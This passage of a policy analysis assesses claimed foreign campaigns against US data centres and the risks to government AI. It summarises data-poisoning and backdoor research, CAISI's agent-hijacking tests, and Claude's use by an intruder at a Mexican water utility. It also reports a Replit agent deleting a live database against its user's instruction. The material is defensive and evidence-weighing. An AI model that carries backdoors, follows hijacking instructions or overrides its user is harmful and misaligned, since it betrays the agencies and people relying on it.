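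The clearest fabrications came from Storm-1516, a Russian operation, and concerned a data centre site in Armenia. It used an imitation of the news site TechCrunch to predict a magnitude-7.4 earthquake there, and an imitation of Gizmodo to claim that the site's power supply was inadequate. These stories show that a Russian operation will lie about data centres, but they provide almost no evidence about opposition in Ohio or Utah.

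404 Media describes hundreds of Facebook pages that addressed Americans state by state, many showing farmland with a message against data centres mown into it. In WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers*, an analyst at the social media research company Graphika says such pages may exist only to make money. The pages are foreign and use AI, but on present evidence they are not a state operation.

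Most of the remaining material was true. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, checked Alethea's examples and found pro-Russian accounts reposting thermal footage from the American broadcaster PBS, and Chinese outlets repackaging stories from Reuters and the *Wall Street Journal*. Alethea did not dispute this, but replied that foreign actors often do not need to invent anything. True reports can still serve a hostile purpose, but when a state broadcaster repeats one under its own name, readers can see who published it, and the remedies for covert accounts do not apply.

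### Allegations that China pays activists

The claim that China finances the protests rests largely on *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes cryptocurrency and American computing infrastructure. The report traces about $278 million that Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai, reportedly gave to six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Some of the groups he funds have published material against American AI companies and export controls. The report also traces more than $2 billion from foreign-tied foundations to American advocacy groups.

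The second figure covers all the causes those foundations support. The institute's figure for groups that oppose data centres is much smaller. It says 12 such groups together received over $39 million from foreign donors, mostly in Switzerland, Britain and Denmark, none of which is a hostile state. The total also doesn't show how much of the money went to work on data centres.

To establish that China paid for the opposition, an investigator would have to show that the money came from the Chinese state, that it funded work against data centres, and that this work changed a decision. The institute documents donations and similar messages. Several of the groups it named deny any Chinese funding or involvement, and the institute itself says that nobody in Singham's network has faced charges under the American law on foreign agents.

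Members of Congress have repeated the allegations with more confidence than the evidence warrants. In early June 2026 three Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI and White House advisers for a briefing by 18 June. Their letter cited evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns against American AI, Gizmodo reported. According to E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, the reports behind the letter point to funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment.

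A few days later Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate. His letter (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026) states that "various investigations" have found the Chinese government to be the Singham network's "ultimate paymaster". The Bitcoin Policy Institute uses the same phrase but attributes it to an Indian police charge sheet, which is an accusation, not a finding, in a case about a news website. On 23 September two House committees asked the tax authorities to investigate nonprofits over "disinformation campaigns" against data centres. ICNL, which tracks such inquiries, notes that the committees relied on OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute. The letters add official weight to the allegations but no independent sources.

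The committees may yet produce better evidence. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairman Smith Issues Subpoenas to CCP-Linked Singham Network Nonprofits* (2026) announces demands for records from three of the groups. In NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*, the committee's chairman, Jason Smith, says the committee has already traced Chinese money to nonprofits that organise data-centre protests. Bank records of payments from a Chinese agency, along with its instructions, would be far stronger evidence than shared slogans.

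### Did the campaigns cause the opposition?

A foreign state can push a message that people already believe for their own reasons. To show that the campaign caused the belief, an assessor needs evidence that the message reached people before they changed their minds and that they would have thought differently without it.

The covert posts reached too few people to move national opinion by one percentage point. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so that would have meant changing about 2.7 million minds, and the ninety posts drew no engagement. State media and the Facebook pages had larger audiences, but nobody has published an estimate of their effect. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact", although it warns elsewhere of stalled permits and radicalised opposition.

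Timing also counts against the covert posts. The polls ask different questions and their results vary widely, so it is safer to follow each series over time. In the first half of 2026, one poll found 32% of Americans opposed to data centres in their area, while another found 71%. The table uses figures from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and the news outlet Heatmap. The Heatmap figures are taken from reports in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) and TechRadar.

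| Share opposed to data centres | First poll | Second poll | Third poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, anywhere in the US | 14% (March 2025) | 42% (December 2025) | 53% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap, near the respondent | Level with support (August 2025) | 71% (May 2026) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Annenberg, in the respondent's area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) | |

In the Change Research series, opposition rose by 39 points, 28 of them before the January posts. Annenberg's 12-point rise came after those posts. By then the accounts Linvill found had probably been silent for months, since X suspended each one after only two or three posts. The timing does not count against an effect from state media in the same way, because those outlets ran critical stories from at least October 2025 through the spring.

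There are also ordinary explanations for the change. Change Research notes that it happened as large construction projects became visible and public hearings brought the issue into mainstream conversation. Opposition also crosses party lines. PhillyVoice reports that 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the Annenberg poll opposed a local data centre. A foreign campaign could in principle cause opposition in both parties, but so could higher electricity bills. After tracking the online debate for a year, Graphika concluded that Americans were leading it.

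A survey reported by Fortune (2026) complicates the domestic explanation, because only 8% of opponents lived near a data centre. Most opponents must have formed their view from news, social media or other people, so propaganda could have had some effect. American journalists and campaigners are at least as plausible an influence, since they reach far more Americans than Chinese state television does.

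Assessors can use invented claims to test for influence, because such claims can be traced. If several residents at a planning hearing repeat a false statistic that first appeared on a covert account, the operation has probably reached them. General complaints about electricity prices are weaker evidence, since residents could have read about prices anywhere. An assessor could search hearing transcripts for invented claims, and check whether opposition rose faster in places the Facebook pages targeted than in similar places they did not target. A faster rise would not prove that the pages caused it, since spammers may choose places where people are already angry.

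### The security case

Governments can have good reason to act against a campaign even if it has not worked. In 2022 the Chinese network Spamouflage, also called Dragonbridge, used fake accounts to attack Lynas Rare Earths over a processing plant planned for Texas. It then attacked Appia Rare Earths & Uranium in Canada and USA Rare Earth. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant both judged that the operators wanted to damage companies challenging China's dominance in these minerals. OpenAI points out that China's five-year plan made advanced rare-earth materials a priority in 2021, and that the Communist Party's recommendations for the next plan, adopted shortly before the breach claims, did the same for AI.

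The precedent makes a Chinese motive more believable and shows operators returning to the same tactic against several companies, so they may try again if a first attempt fails. It is weaker evidence that Beijing ordered the data-centre posts. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, describes the operators as working on behalf of Beijing, but OpenAI tied them only to a probable contractor for provincial governments. Such a contractor might have chosen the topic itself to impress a client.

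A small operation could also have a large effect in local politics. A county board may decide on a project worth billions after hearing from a few dozen residents, so organising or frightening a handful of people might matter more than reaching millions. The House committee's letter cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or obstructed about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone. Masley, who is sceptical of the whole theory, accepts that fringe groups linked to a donor aligned with the Chinese Communist Party have helped many angry locals to block data centres in one or two places. Linvill told NPR, in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, that quiet Chinese payments to influencers were impossible to rule out but unnecessary, because so many people sincerely object.

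### How the charge is turned on critics

Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, said there was "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of protests against the project were proxies for the Chinese government. According to Richards, O'Leary later admitted to having no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. One of the groups O'Leary named, Alliance for a Better Utah, had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. NPR checked its tax documents and found no sign of the millions O'Leary had alleged. The project shrank to a quarter of its original size after the president of the Utah Senate raised concerns.

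Roth, of the media watchdog Project Censored, worries that findings about data centres will spread into a general suspicion of anyone who criticises AI, and that critics will censor themselves to avoid it. There are signs of this. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes posts from September 2026 in which President Trump called opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. It connects these posts with a Justice Department notice issued the same week, which by Klippenstein's account told people to notify the government if their public activity, including demonstrations, furthers a foreign power's goals. The notice names no AI protests, so the connection is Klippenstein's inference. But a test based on whose goals a protest serves would apply to people who have never had contact with a foreign government, such as a farmer who opposes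 a data centre that a Chinese official also wants stopped.

Many of those making the charge have money at stake. OpenAI needs data centres and was a target of the Chinese network. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres. Alethea sells protection against the campaigns it reports. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) describes similar accusations from industry groups. These interests do not make the findings false. OpenAI's account is more credible because it admits that the operation failed, when a story of foreign success would have suited the company better. X named no accounts, which left others less to check, and Linvill's search made X's discovery look much smaller.

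Some responses do not require settling whether foreign campaigns caused the opposition. FDD proposes sanctions on Chinese influence contractors and the officials who hire them, along with visa restrictions and help for companies that want to sue. With sound attribution, a government could use these measures against the operators without claiming that they created the opposition, and without investigating people who share their view. Platforms can likewise remove accounts for being fake, whatever opinions they express.

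### The missing evidence on government use of AI

None of these investigations describes a covert foreign campaign to stop a government from using AI, and no such case appears to be public. The closest example is a March 2026 article in Peoples Dispatch, which the Bitcoin Policy Institute places in Singham's network. The article attacked the use of Anthropic's Claude and Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system, in the war on Iran. But the outlet published it openly, and the claim that China directs the network remains an allegation. Many people with no foreign ties also object to the use of these systems.

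The false story of a ChatGPT breach could also slow government AI adoption by raising security fears. A ministry that believed it might postpone a contract. However, the accounts had few or no followers, and OpenAI reported no attempt to reach officials.

Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of opposition to government AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's polls, while the share of Americans expecting AI to harm the country over the next ten years stayed at 39%. However, in an August 2026 survey reported by ITIF, a technology policy institute, most people supported data centres for online banking or video streaming, but support fell when the purpose was training AI. Dislike of AI may therefore increase opposition to data centres, but there is less evidence so far that opposition to data centres increases dislike of AI.

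The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A campaign to delay a tax office's AI assistant might need to worry only a dozen legislators or the officials who sign the contract. It could reach them through letters, complaints and consultation responses, which neither X nor Alethea monitors. Chinese operators have at least considered this route, since the plan against Sanae Takaichi included complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents. The public bodies that receive such messages hold the best evidence. Before they blame a foreign state for a burst of complaints about an AI system, they should check whether the senders exist and whether their claims about the system are true.

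## Assessing attacks on the AI systems governments use

A hostile state that wants to slow a rival's AI adoption could tamper with the AI systems the rival's ministries use, or give officials there reason to think somebody has. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that several kinds of tampering work, but there is very little public evidence that states have used them against governments.

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Does a language model help? | Shown in tests | Public cases |
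|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Web pages or code that a developer collects for training | A little, by writing varied documents | A few hundred documents changed small models | One researcher's account of altering DeepSeek-R1 |
| Backdoor added in later training | A developer's curated training examples, or the model's files | A little, by writing examples | A trigger made models comply with harmful requests | None known against a government |
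| Agent hijacking | Any text the agent will read, such as an email | Yes, by rewording an attack until it works | Attackers hijacked every leading model in a large competition | None known by a state against a government's agent |
| Compromised supplier | An employee, a stolen password or an unnoticed component | Yes for break-ins, less for recruiting insiders | Little public testing | Attempted break-ins and theft, but no known tampering |
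| Flooding a public service | A public web form or address | Yes, by making every submission different | People could not tell machine-written comments from real ones | Millions of fake comments in 2017, without language models |

Data poisoning and backdoors overlap, because poisoning the training data is one way to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to reveal sabotage, and think a systematic political bias would also be fairly easy to find. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. They worry most about "secret loyalties", in which a model would need no trigger and would work for the attacker in any situation, though they thought models at the time were not yet capable of this.

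An attacker who wants officials to distrust AI might prefer a visible failure to a hidden flaw. For example, a benefits assistant that suddenly wrote nonsense to claimants would embarrass the ministry using it.

### The 250-document study

The best-known test of data poisoning comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker has to control a certain share of a model's training data or only a certain number of documents. If the attacker needs a certain share, larger models are harder to poison, because developers train them on more data.

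The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on their share of the data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

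The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. This behaviour is more dangerous than gibberish, but the attacker would have to infiltrate the developer or a contractor that supplies the examples, rather than just put up a web page.

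The study does not show that 250 documents would compromise a model that a government uses. Leading models have many times more than 13 billion weights, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for them. It is also unclear whether so few documents could teach a model something complicated, such as putting security flaws into code. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages. In one experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

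The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them collected and past the developer's filters. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Attackers may be able to overcome it. Souly and colleagues cite an argument that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that developers collect.

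Some policy writers have claimed more than the study supports. Banerjee and Aarne read it as suggesting that a small number of documents can poison models of any size. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) concludes that a sophisticated attacker could compromise one of today's most capable systems this way. A safer conclusion is that size alone gives a model little protection. The study also implies that language models give a poisoner little extra help, since one person could write 250 documents by hand.

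### Poisoning and suppliers outside the laboratory

Banerjee and Aarne say that poisoning is already happening to real systems, and they give DeepSeek-R1 as an example. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne cite an account that Pliny co-wrote, and Mahmood cites Banerjee and Aarne, so an assessor should count all three as one source.

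If the account is right, an outsider with no special access got material into the training of a major model. The harm was probably small, because R1's safeguards were weak anyway. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a later version of R1 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

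An attacker inside a supplier could do much more, such as switch off the filters that catch poisoned data. Mahmood cites a Chinese espionage group that tried to get into OpenAI with deceptive emails, and a Google researcher convicted in 2026 of taking AI technology to China. These cases show that spies want access to AI companies, but they aren't evidence of tampering, because copying a model leaves the original unchanged.

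Mahmood also considers it a security threat that more than 40% of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. That figure is not evidence that any of them did anything wrong. Better evidence could come from the proposed exercises in which a red team tries to corrupt a model during training.

### CAISI's hijacking tests

Agent hijacking requires less access than any other attack on the AI itself. An agent receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. If a tax office uses an agent to sort its post, anyone can put instructions for the agent in a letter to the office. Officials may not notice the hijacking, since they often see only the agent's final answer.

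The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published several tests of agent hijacking. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes CAISI's early work on an agent that ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in simulated offices, bank accounts and similar settings. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used while designing it. A supplier's claim that its agent resists known attacks is therefore weak evidence that the agent would resist attacks a state designed specifically for it.

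Repeated attempts also raised the attackers' average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had been an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 would have succeeded almost every time, so the model must have resisted some tasks much more consistently than others. An agency should therefore ask for each task's result, because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as a malicious program that takes over an official's computer.

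A later competition tested newer models on a much larger scale. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. Each model faced more than 19,000 attempts on average, so a single success is weak evidence of how safe a model is in everyday use. The differences between models are more useful to a government choosing one. Some were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always more resistant. Attacks that beat a resistant model also tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who prepares for the best-defended agency may therefore be able to use the same attack on the others.

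In its September 2025 comparison of Chinese and American models, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent deceptive emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords.

A twelvefold difference could mean 1% against 12%, or 5% against 60%, so an agency would need the underlying rates to estimate its risk. CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates. The department therefore had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make it wrong. The test provides no evidence that DeepSeek or the Chinese government made the model easy to hijack on purpose, since the model may just have had less security training.

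### Flooding public services

A state can also swamp a public service without tampering with its software. It could send thousands of invented complaints, benefit claims or consultation responses, and staff would fall behind. If most of the responses to a consultation were invented, an AI-generated summary of them might mislead ministers into thinking that most of the public opposes a plan.

Flooding a government consultation with fake comments does not require a language model. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, and one college student used software to submit 7.7 million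 opposing it.

Language models can make fake public comments harder to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early model to write 1,001 comments for a federal consultation on Medicaid in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments the agency received, and people who tried to tell them from real ones did no better than chance, even though the model wrote far less well than current models do.

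No public case shows a foreign state flooding a government's AI system with submissions, though the Chinese operators who filed false complaints against critics' social media accounts used a similar method. Flooding could also help an attacker hijack an agent, since each submission is another chance to make the agent follow hidden instructions.

### Chinese open-weight models in government supply chains

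A government may also be using a rival state's model without knowing it. A contractor can download an open-weight model, retrain and rename it, and build it into a product that an agency then buys.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee compare this with the spread of Huawei's network equipment. Congress heard warnings about Huawei in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argue that AI models will be harder to trace than equipment, and that replacing a model can take months.

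The investigation's evidence comes mostly from private business. It covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. This is good evidence that such models have entered American software, but weaker evidence about how many government systems contain them.

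In an order dated 24 July 2026 and made public in October, DHS told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order also covers other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's technology, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). It exempts national security systems and lets agencies request exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses may still use DeepSeek.

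The order does not apply to other Chinese developers, such as Alibaba. The Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) describes a bill that would ban all AI models from foreign adversaries on federal systems.

The dispute is easier to judge if an assessor keeps three risks apart:

- **Data reaching China.** This is a serious concern when officials use DeepSeek's own app or website. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 partly because of its data collection. The risk is much smaller when an agency runs the downloaded model on its own machines.
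- **Weak security.** CAISI's tests support this concern, which applies wherever the model runs. Criminals and other states could exploit the weakness as easily as China could. But the tests are more than a year old, and CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, covers capability and cost, not hijacking.
- **A deliberate backdoor.** CAISI's published findings include no example. The House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss such differences in behaviour, which is true, but it means that no test could clear a Chinese model. The same is true of American models, which is why Banerjee and Aarne want the government to test those as well.

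The main argument for using Chinese models is price. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. But in its newer evaluation, V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, though CAISI judged it to be about eight months behind the leading American models. A ban therefore costs agencies more than it would have in 2025. As a remedy, Congress is considering legislation to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

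A ministry that handles sensitive records has good reason to avoid Chinese models even without proof of a backdoor, because it can buy alternatives and the harm from a mistake could be large. But a ban only works if contractors have to disclose which model their product is built on. An agency that can't find out may have to suspend a project while it investigates, in which case China would have delayed the project without an attack.

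### The argument from doubt

Some people take this reasoning further and argue that an adversary need only create doubt. On this view, agencies that fear somebody has compromised their AI will delay deploying it, and the delay helps the adversary. The argument is plausible, but some of its steps have better evidence than others.

Officials' statements are good evidence that they are worried. Mahmood quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, naming model poisoning and insider threats at AI companies as concerns. The Labor Department's chief AI officer has said agents need stronger safeguards than other AI tools.

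It is much less clear that hostile states caused the worry, because officials have other reasons to be careful with agents. Some of the worry comes from public bodies doing their job, as when GAO told Congress in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025) that, according to NIST and others, nobody can fully secure an AI system. Some comes from accidents that involve no attacker. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to.

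The usual evidence that fear delays deployment is a statement by CAISI. In January 2026 it asked companies and researchers for advice on securing AI agents, and NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* said that the security challenges "hinder adoption today". The statement is about AI agents in general, though Mahmood presents it as a finding about US government agencies. NIST did not say how many projects were late or by how long, and the challenges it listed include agents that cause harm with no attacker present. In its formal notice, CAISI (2026) said more cautiously that the risks may "curb adoption" if nobody deals with them.

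*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that security concerns are a barrier to AI adoption. This is some evidence that the barrier exists, but it doesn't show how large the barrier is, because people who answer a government request about security are likely to think that security matters, and some of them sell security products or services.

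Usage figures suggest that fear has not stopped federal agencies from adopting AI. The first two rows of the table come from Banerjee and Aarne, and the last two from a July 2025 GAO review of 11 agencies.

| Measure of federal use | Figure | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who use AI daily or several times a week | 64% | A survey, with no measure of what they use it for |
| Potential value of Defense Department AI contracts | $269 million in August 2022, $4.3 billion in August 2023 | Potential value is not spending, and the data are old |
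| AI uses that agencies reported | 571 in 2023, 1,110 in 2024 | A small trial counts as much as a national system |
| Generative AI uses that agencies reported | 32 in 2023, 282 in 2024 | As above |

The 64% figure covers federal employees who use AI daily or several times a week, but Banerjee and Aarne's own summary says that over 60% use it "daily".

None of these figures separates agents from chatbots. If officials are using chatbots freely while security reviews hold up agents, Mahmood could be right about agents even though overall use is growing fast. To find out, an assessor would need to compare how quickly agencies and private companies adopt agents for similar work, then examine the reasons for any gap.

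Fear of attack is also only one possible reason for slow adoption. In the same review, agencies told GAO that they struggled to comply with existing federal policies, find enough technical resources and money, and keep their rules on AI use up to date. Mahmood also blames a risk-averse culture. A ministry that can't hire engineers or complete a purchase will adopt AI late even if China does nothing to interfere.

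Even a long security review may not delay a launch if it happens while the system is being bought. Suppose, using invented figures, that a tax office needs nine months to buy an AI assistant and checks its security during that time. If fear of Chinese attacks lengthens the check from two months to five, the assistant still arrives after nine months. An official could truthfully say that the office spent three extra months on security because of China, even though the extra work did not delay the launch.

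Whether delay helps a rival depends on the system. Delaying an AI tax assistant wastes the public's time and money but gives China no obvious advantage. Delaying software that finds weaknesses in military networks could matter a great deal. Rivals have the same problem. If Chinese agencies rely on DeepSeek's models, CAISI's results suggest that they have at least as much reason to worry about hijacking.

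### When caution is justified

The main objection to the argument from doubt is that an adversary does not win when an agency is cautious for good reason. If an AI agent really is easy to hijack, the agency is sensible to wait until the agent is safer.

In an invented example, an AI agent would save a benefits office $2 million a month, and a successful hijacking in its first year would cost $100 million. Two months of extra testing would cost $4 million in lost savings and cut the chance of a hijacking by 70%. On these figures, the testing would be worth the delay if the chance of a hijacking without it were above about 6%.

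| Chance of a hijacking without the tests | Chance with the tests | Expected loss avoided | Net result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | $7 million | Gains $3 million |
| 2% | 0.6% | $1.4 million | Loses $2.6 million |

If the true chance is 10%, the office should run the tests. A minister who cancelled the two months of testing, calling them a win for China, would leave the office $3 million worse off on average. If the true chance is 2% but a rival has convinced the office that it is 10%, the rival has cost the office $2.6 million just by creating doubt. An adversary therefore gains from doubt when it makes officials overestimate a risk, and how much it gains depends on how far their estimate is from the truth.

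A rival that can really hijack agents still burdens governments, just as burglars make people buy locks. Making the agents more secure would reduce that burden, but reassuring officials would not. The argument from doubt can help an attacker if agencies skip their tests because of it, since a serious breach after a rushed launch could set adoption back by much more than two months.

An agency can also be too cautious even when no adversary is trying to discourage it from using AI. Nobody can fully secure an AI system, so an agency that demands proof of complete safety will never deploy one. It has to decide how much risk to accept for each job, and it should accept less for an agent that can make payments than for one that drafts letters.

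If an assessor is told that fear of foreign attack is delaying a government AI system, they should ask for the project's schedule and security review. These should show what officials feared, what prompted the fear, and whether the system would have launched sooner without it. If the fear came from a test like CAISI's, the agency has a security problem to fix. If it came from an anonymous post or a complaint filed under an invented identity, that would be better evidence for the argument from doubt than anything now public.

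## Judging AI's part in real attacks on infrastructure

In 2026 attackers interfered with water utilities in at least a dozen American states and with refrigeration in at least 11 European countries. That year, investigators also found hackers using language models to prepare attacks on industrial equipment. Nobody has yet shown publicly that a model contributed to any of the damage. To judge a claim that one did, an assessor needs to know what such an attack involves and which parts a model makes easier.

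### From finding a target to causing a physical effect

| Stage | What a model can add | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Find equipment | It sorts scan results and recognises industrial systems on an office network | The equipment has to be reachable |
| Prepare tools | It explains manuals, and writes and corrects scripts | Scripts need testing on the right type of controller |
| Get in | It lists known weaknesses and default passwords | A changed password or a missing connection can stop the attack |
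| Learn the process | It helps interpret files and readings from the plant | Much of the meaning is particular to the site |
| Cause the effect | It can suggest what to change | Safety equipment and staff may prevent the damage |

Models help most in the first two stages, where they supply specialist knowledge and code and speed up the work. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks, who says attackers once might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Another company, Claroty, says it used AI to repeat six months of such research in 28 minutes.

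A model helps less with gaining access. It can supply a controller's default password, but it will seldom guess a password that a careful engineer has chosen, and it can't reach a controller with no outside connection.

Process knowledge, an understanding of what the equipment does at a particular site, is also hard to get from a model. An intruder who reads the memory of a water tank's PLC sees a list of numbers. One of them may be the level at which the pump starts, but another utility's engineer may have stored that level somewhere else.

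An attacker needs very little of this knowledge to lock an owner out of a controller, but usually needs more to cause deliberate damage. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes an attack on an Israeli refrigeration system that required expertise in both Windows software and the physics of refrigerants. Mass-produced equipment makes the task easier because hundreds of shops may use the same controller in much the same way, so an attacker who understands one shop's freezer largely understands the others.

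The most detailed public record of AI in an attempt on industrial equipment comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several government organisations, and the security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of the attacker's files. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security firm Dragos, covers one victim, the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Dragos examined more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts.

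The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that linked the office to the industrial systems and identified it as a valuable target, though it had not been briefed on such systems. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. Every attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

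In this case a model found the route to the industrial systems within hours and built the tools, but it could not get past a password. The attack went no further, so it provides no evidence about whether a model could have worked out how the water system ran or how to damage it. Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks, reaches the restrained conclusion that current models offer no new capabilities specific to industrial systems but make it easier for intruders already in the office network to notice those systems.

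### The advisory of August 2026

In the Siemens case, the attackers targeted the controllers directly. In their advisory of 19 August 2026, NSA and its partners say the attackers used internet scanning services to find Siemens S7 controllers that were exposed or poorly separated from other networks. They used AI to write scripts from public information, disguised the scripts as monitoring tools, and got into devices that had default passwords or very weak protection. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings.

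The agencies were less certain about intent, judging that the activity was "likely" meant to map targets and develop the ability to disrupt them later. They reported no physical damage. They were also unclear about how far the actors had gone, since they describe writing to controllers as already happening in one passage and as a future step in another. An assessor would need to know whether anyone changed a controller that was running real equipment, or only a test device.

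The weaknesses were already known. They included default passwords, badly configured equipment and published software flaws that owners had not patched. Fixing them would have made owners much safer from these actors, whether or not the actors used AI.

The agencies also say that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to write working attack scripts. This is plausible, but they published no comparison with attackers working without AI and did not explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. Readers therefore have to rely on the agencies' considerable authority, though an official with the right clearance could ask to see the basis for the claim.

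*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security. Proctor calls the activity the first half of an attack and says the second half is "cheap once the first half is done". He is probably right about attackers who only want to lock out the owner or stop a machine. His claim is less convincing for an attack meant to damage a particular plant, because the attacker still has to learn how that plant works.

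The agencies did not name the actor, but Anomali's *Iran / Israel Conflict* (2026), a security company's running account of the war, lists the activity under CyberAv3ngers, a group that American agencies tie to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). This has some circumstantial support, because federal agencies had said in July that Iran-affiliated hackers were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens. But exposed controllers attract many kinds of intruder, and the tools may not match. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), researchers think the group probably connected to its targets with standard engineering software, whereas the August advisory describes custom scripts. One group could use both methods, so the difference doesn't rule out CyberAv3ngers, but assessors should treat Anomali's attribution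 as a hypothesis.

### CyberAv3ngers and its use of AI

CyberAv3ngers was disrupting water systems before anyone reported that it used AI. In November 2023 the group compromised controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the following month it cut off water in part of County Mayo, Ireland, for two days. American law enforcement agencies said it got into US water systems with default usernames and passwords. An assessor can use these attacks as a baseline for what the group could do with simple methods.

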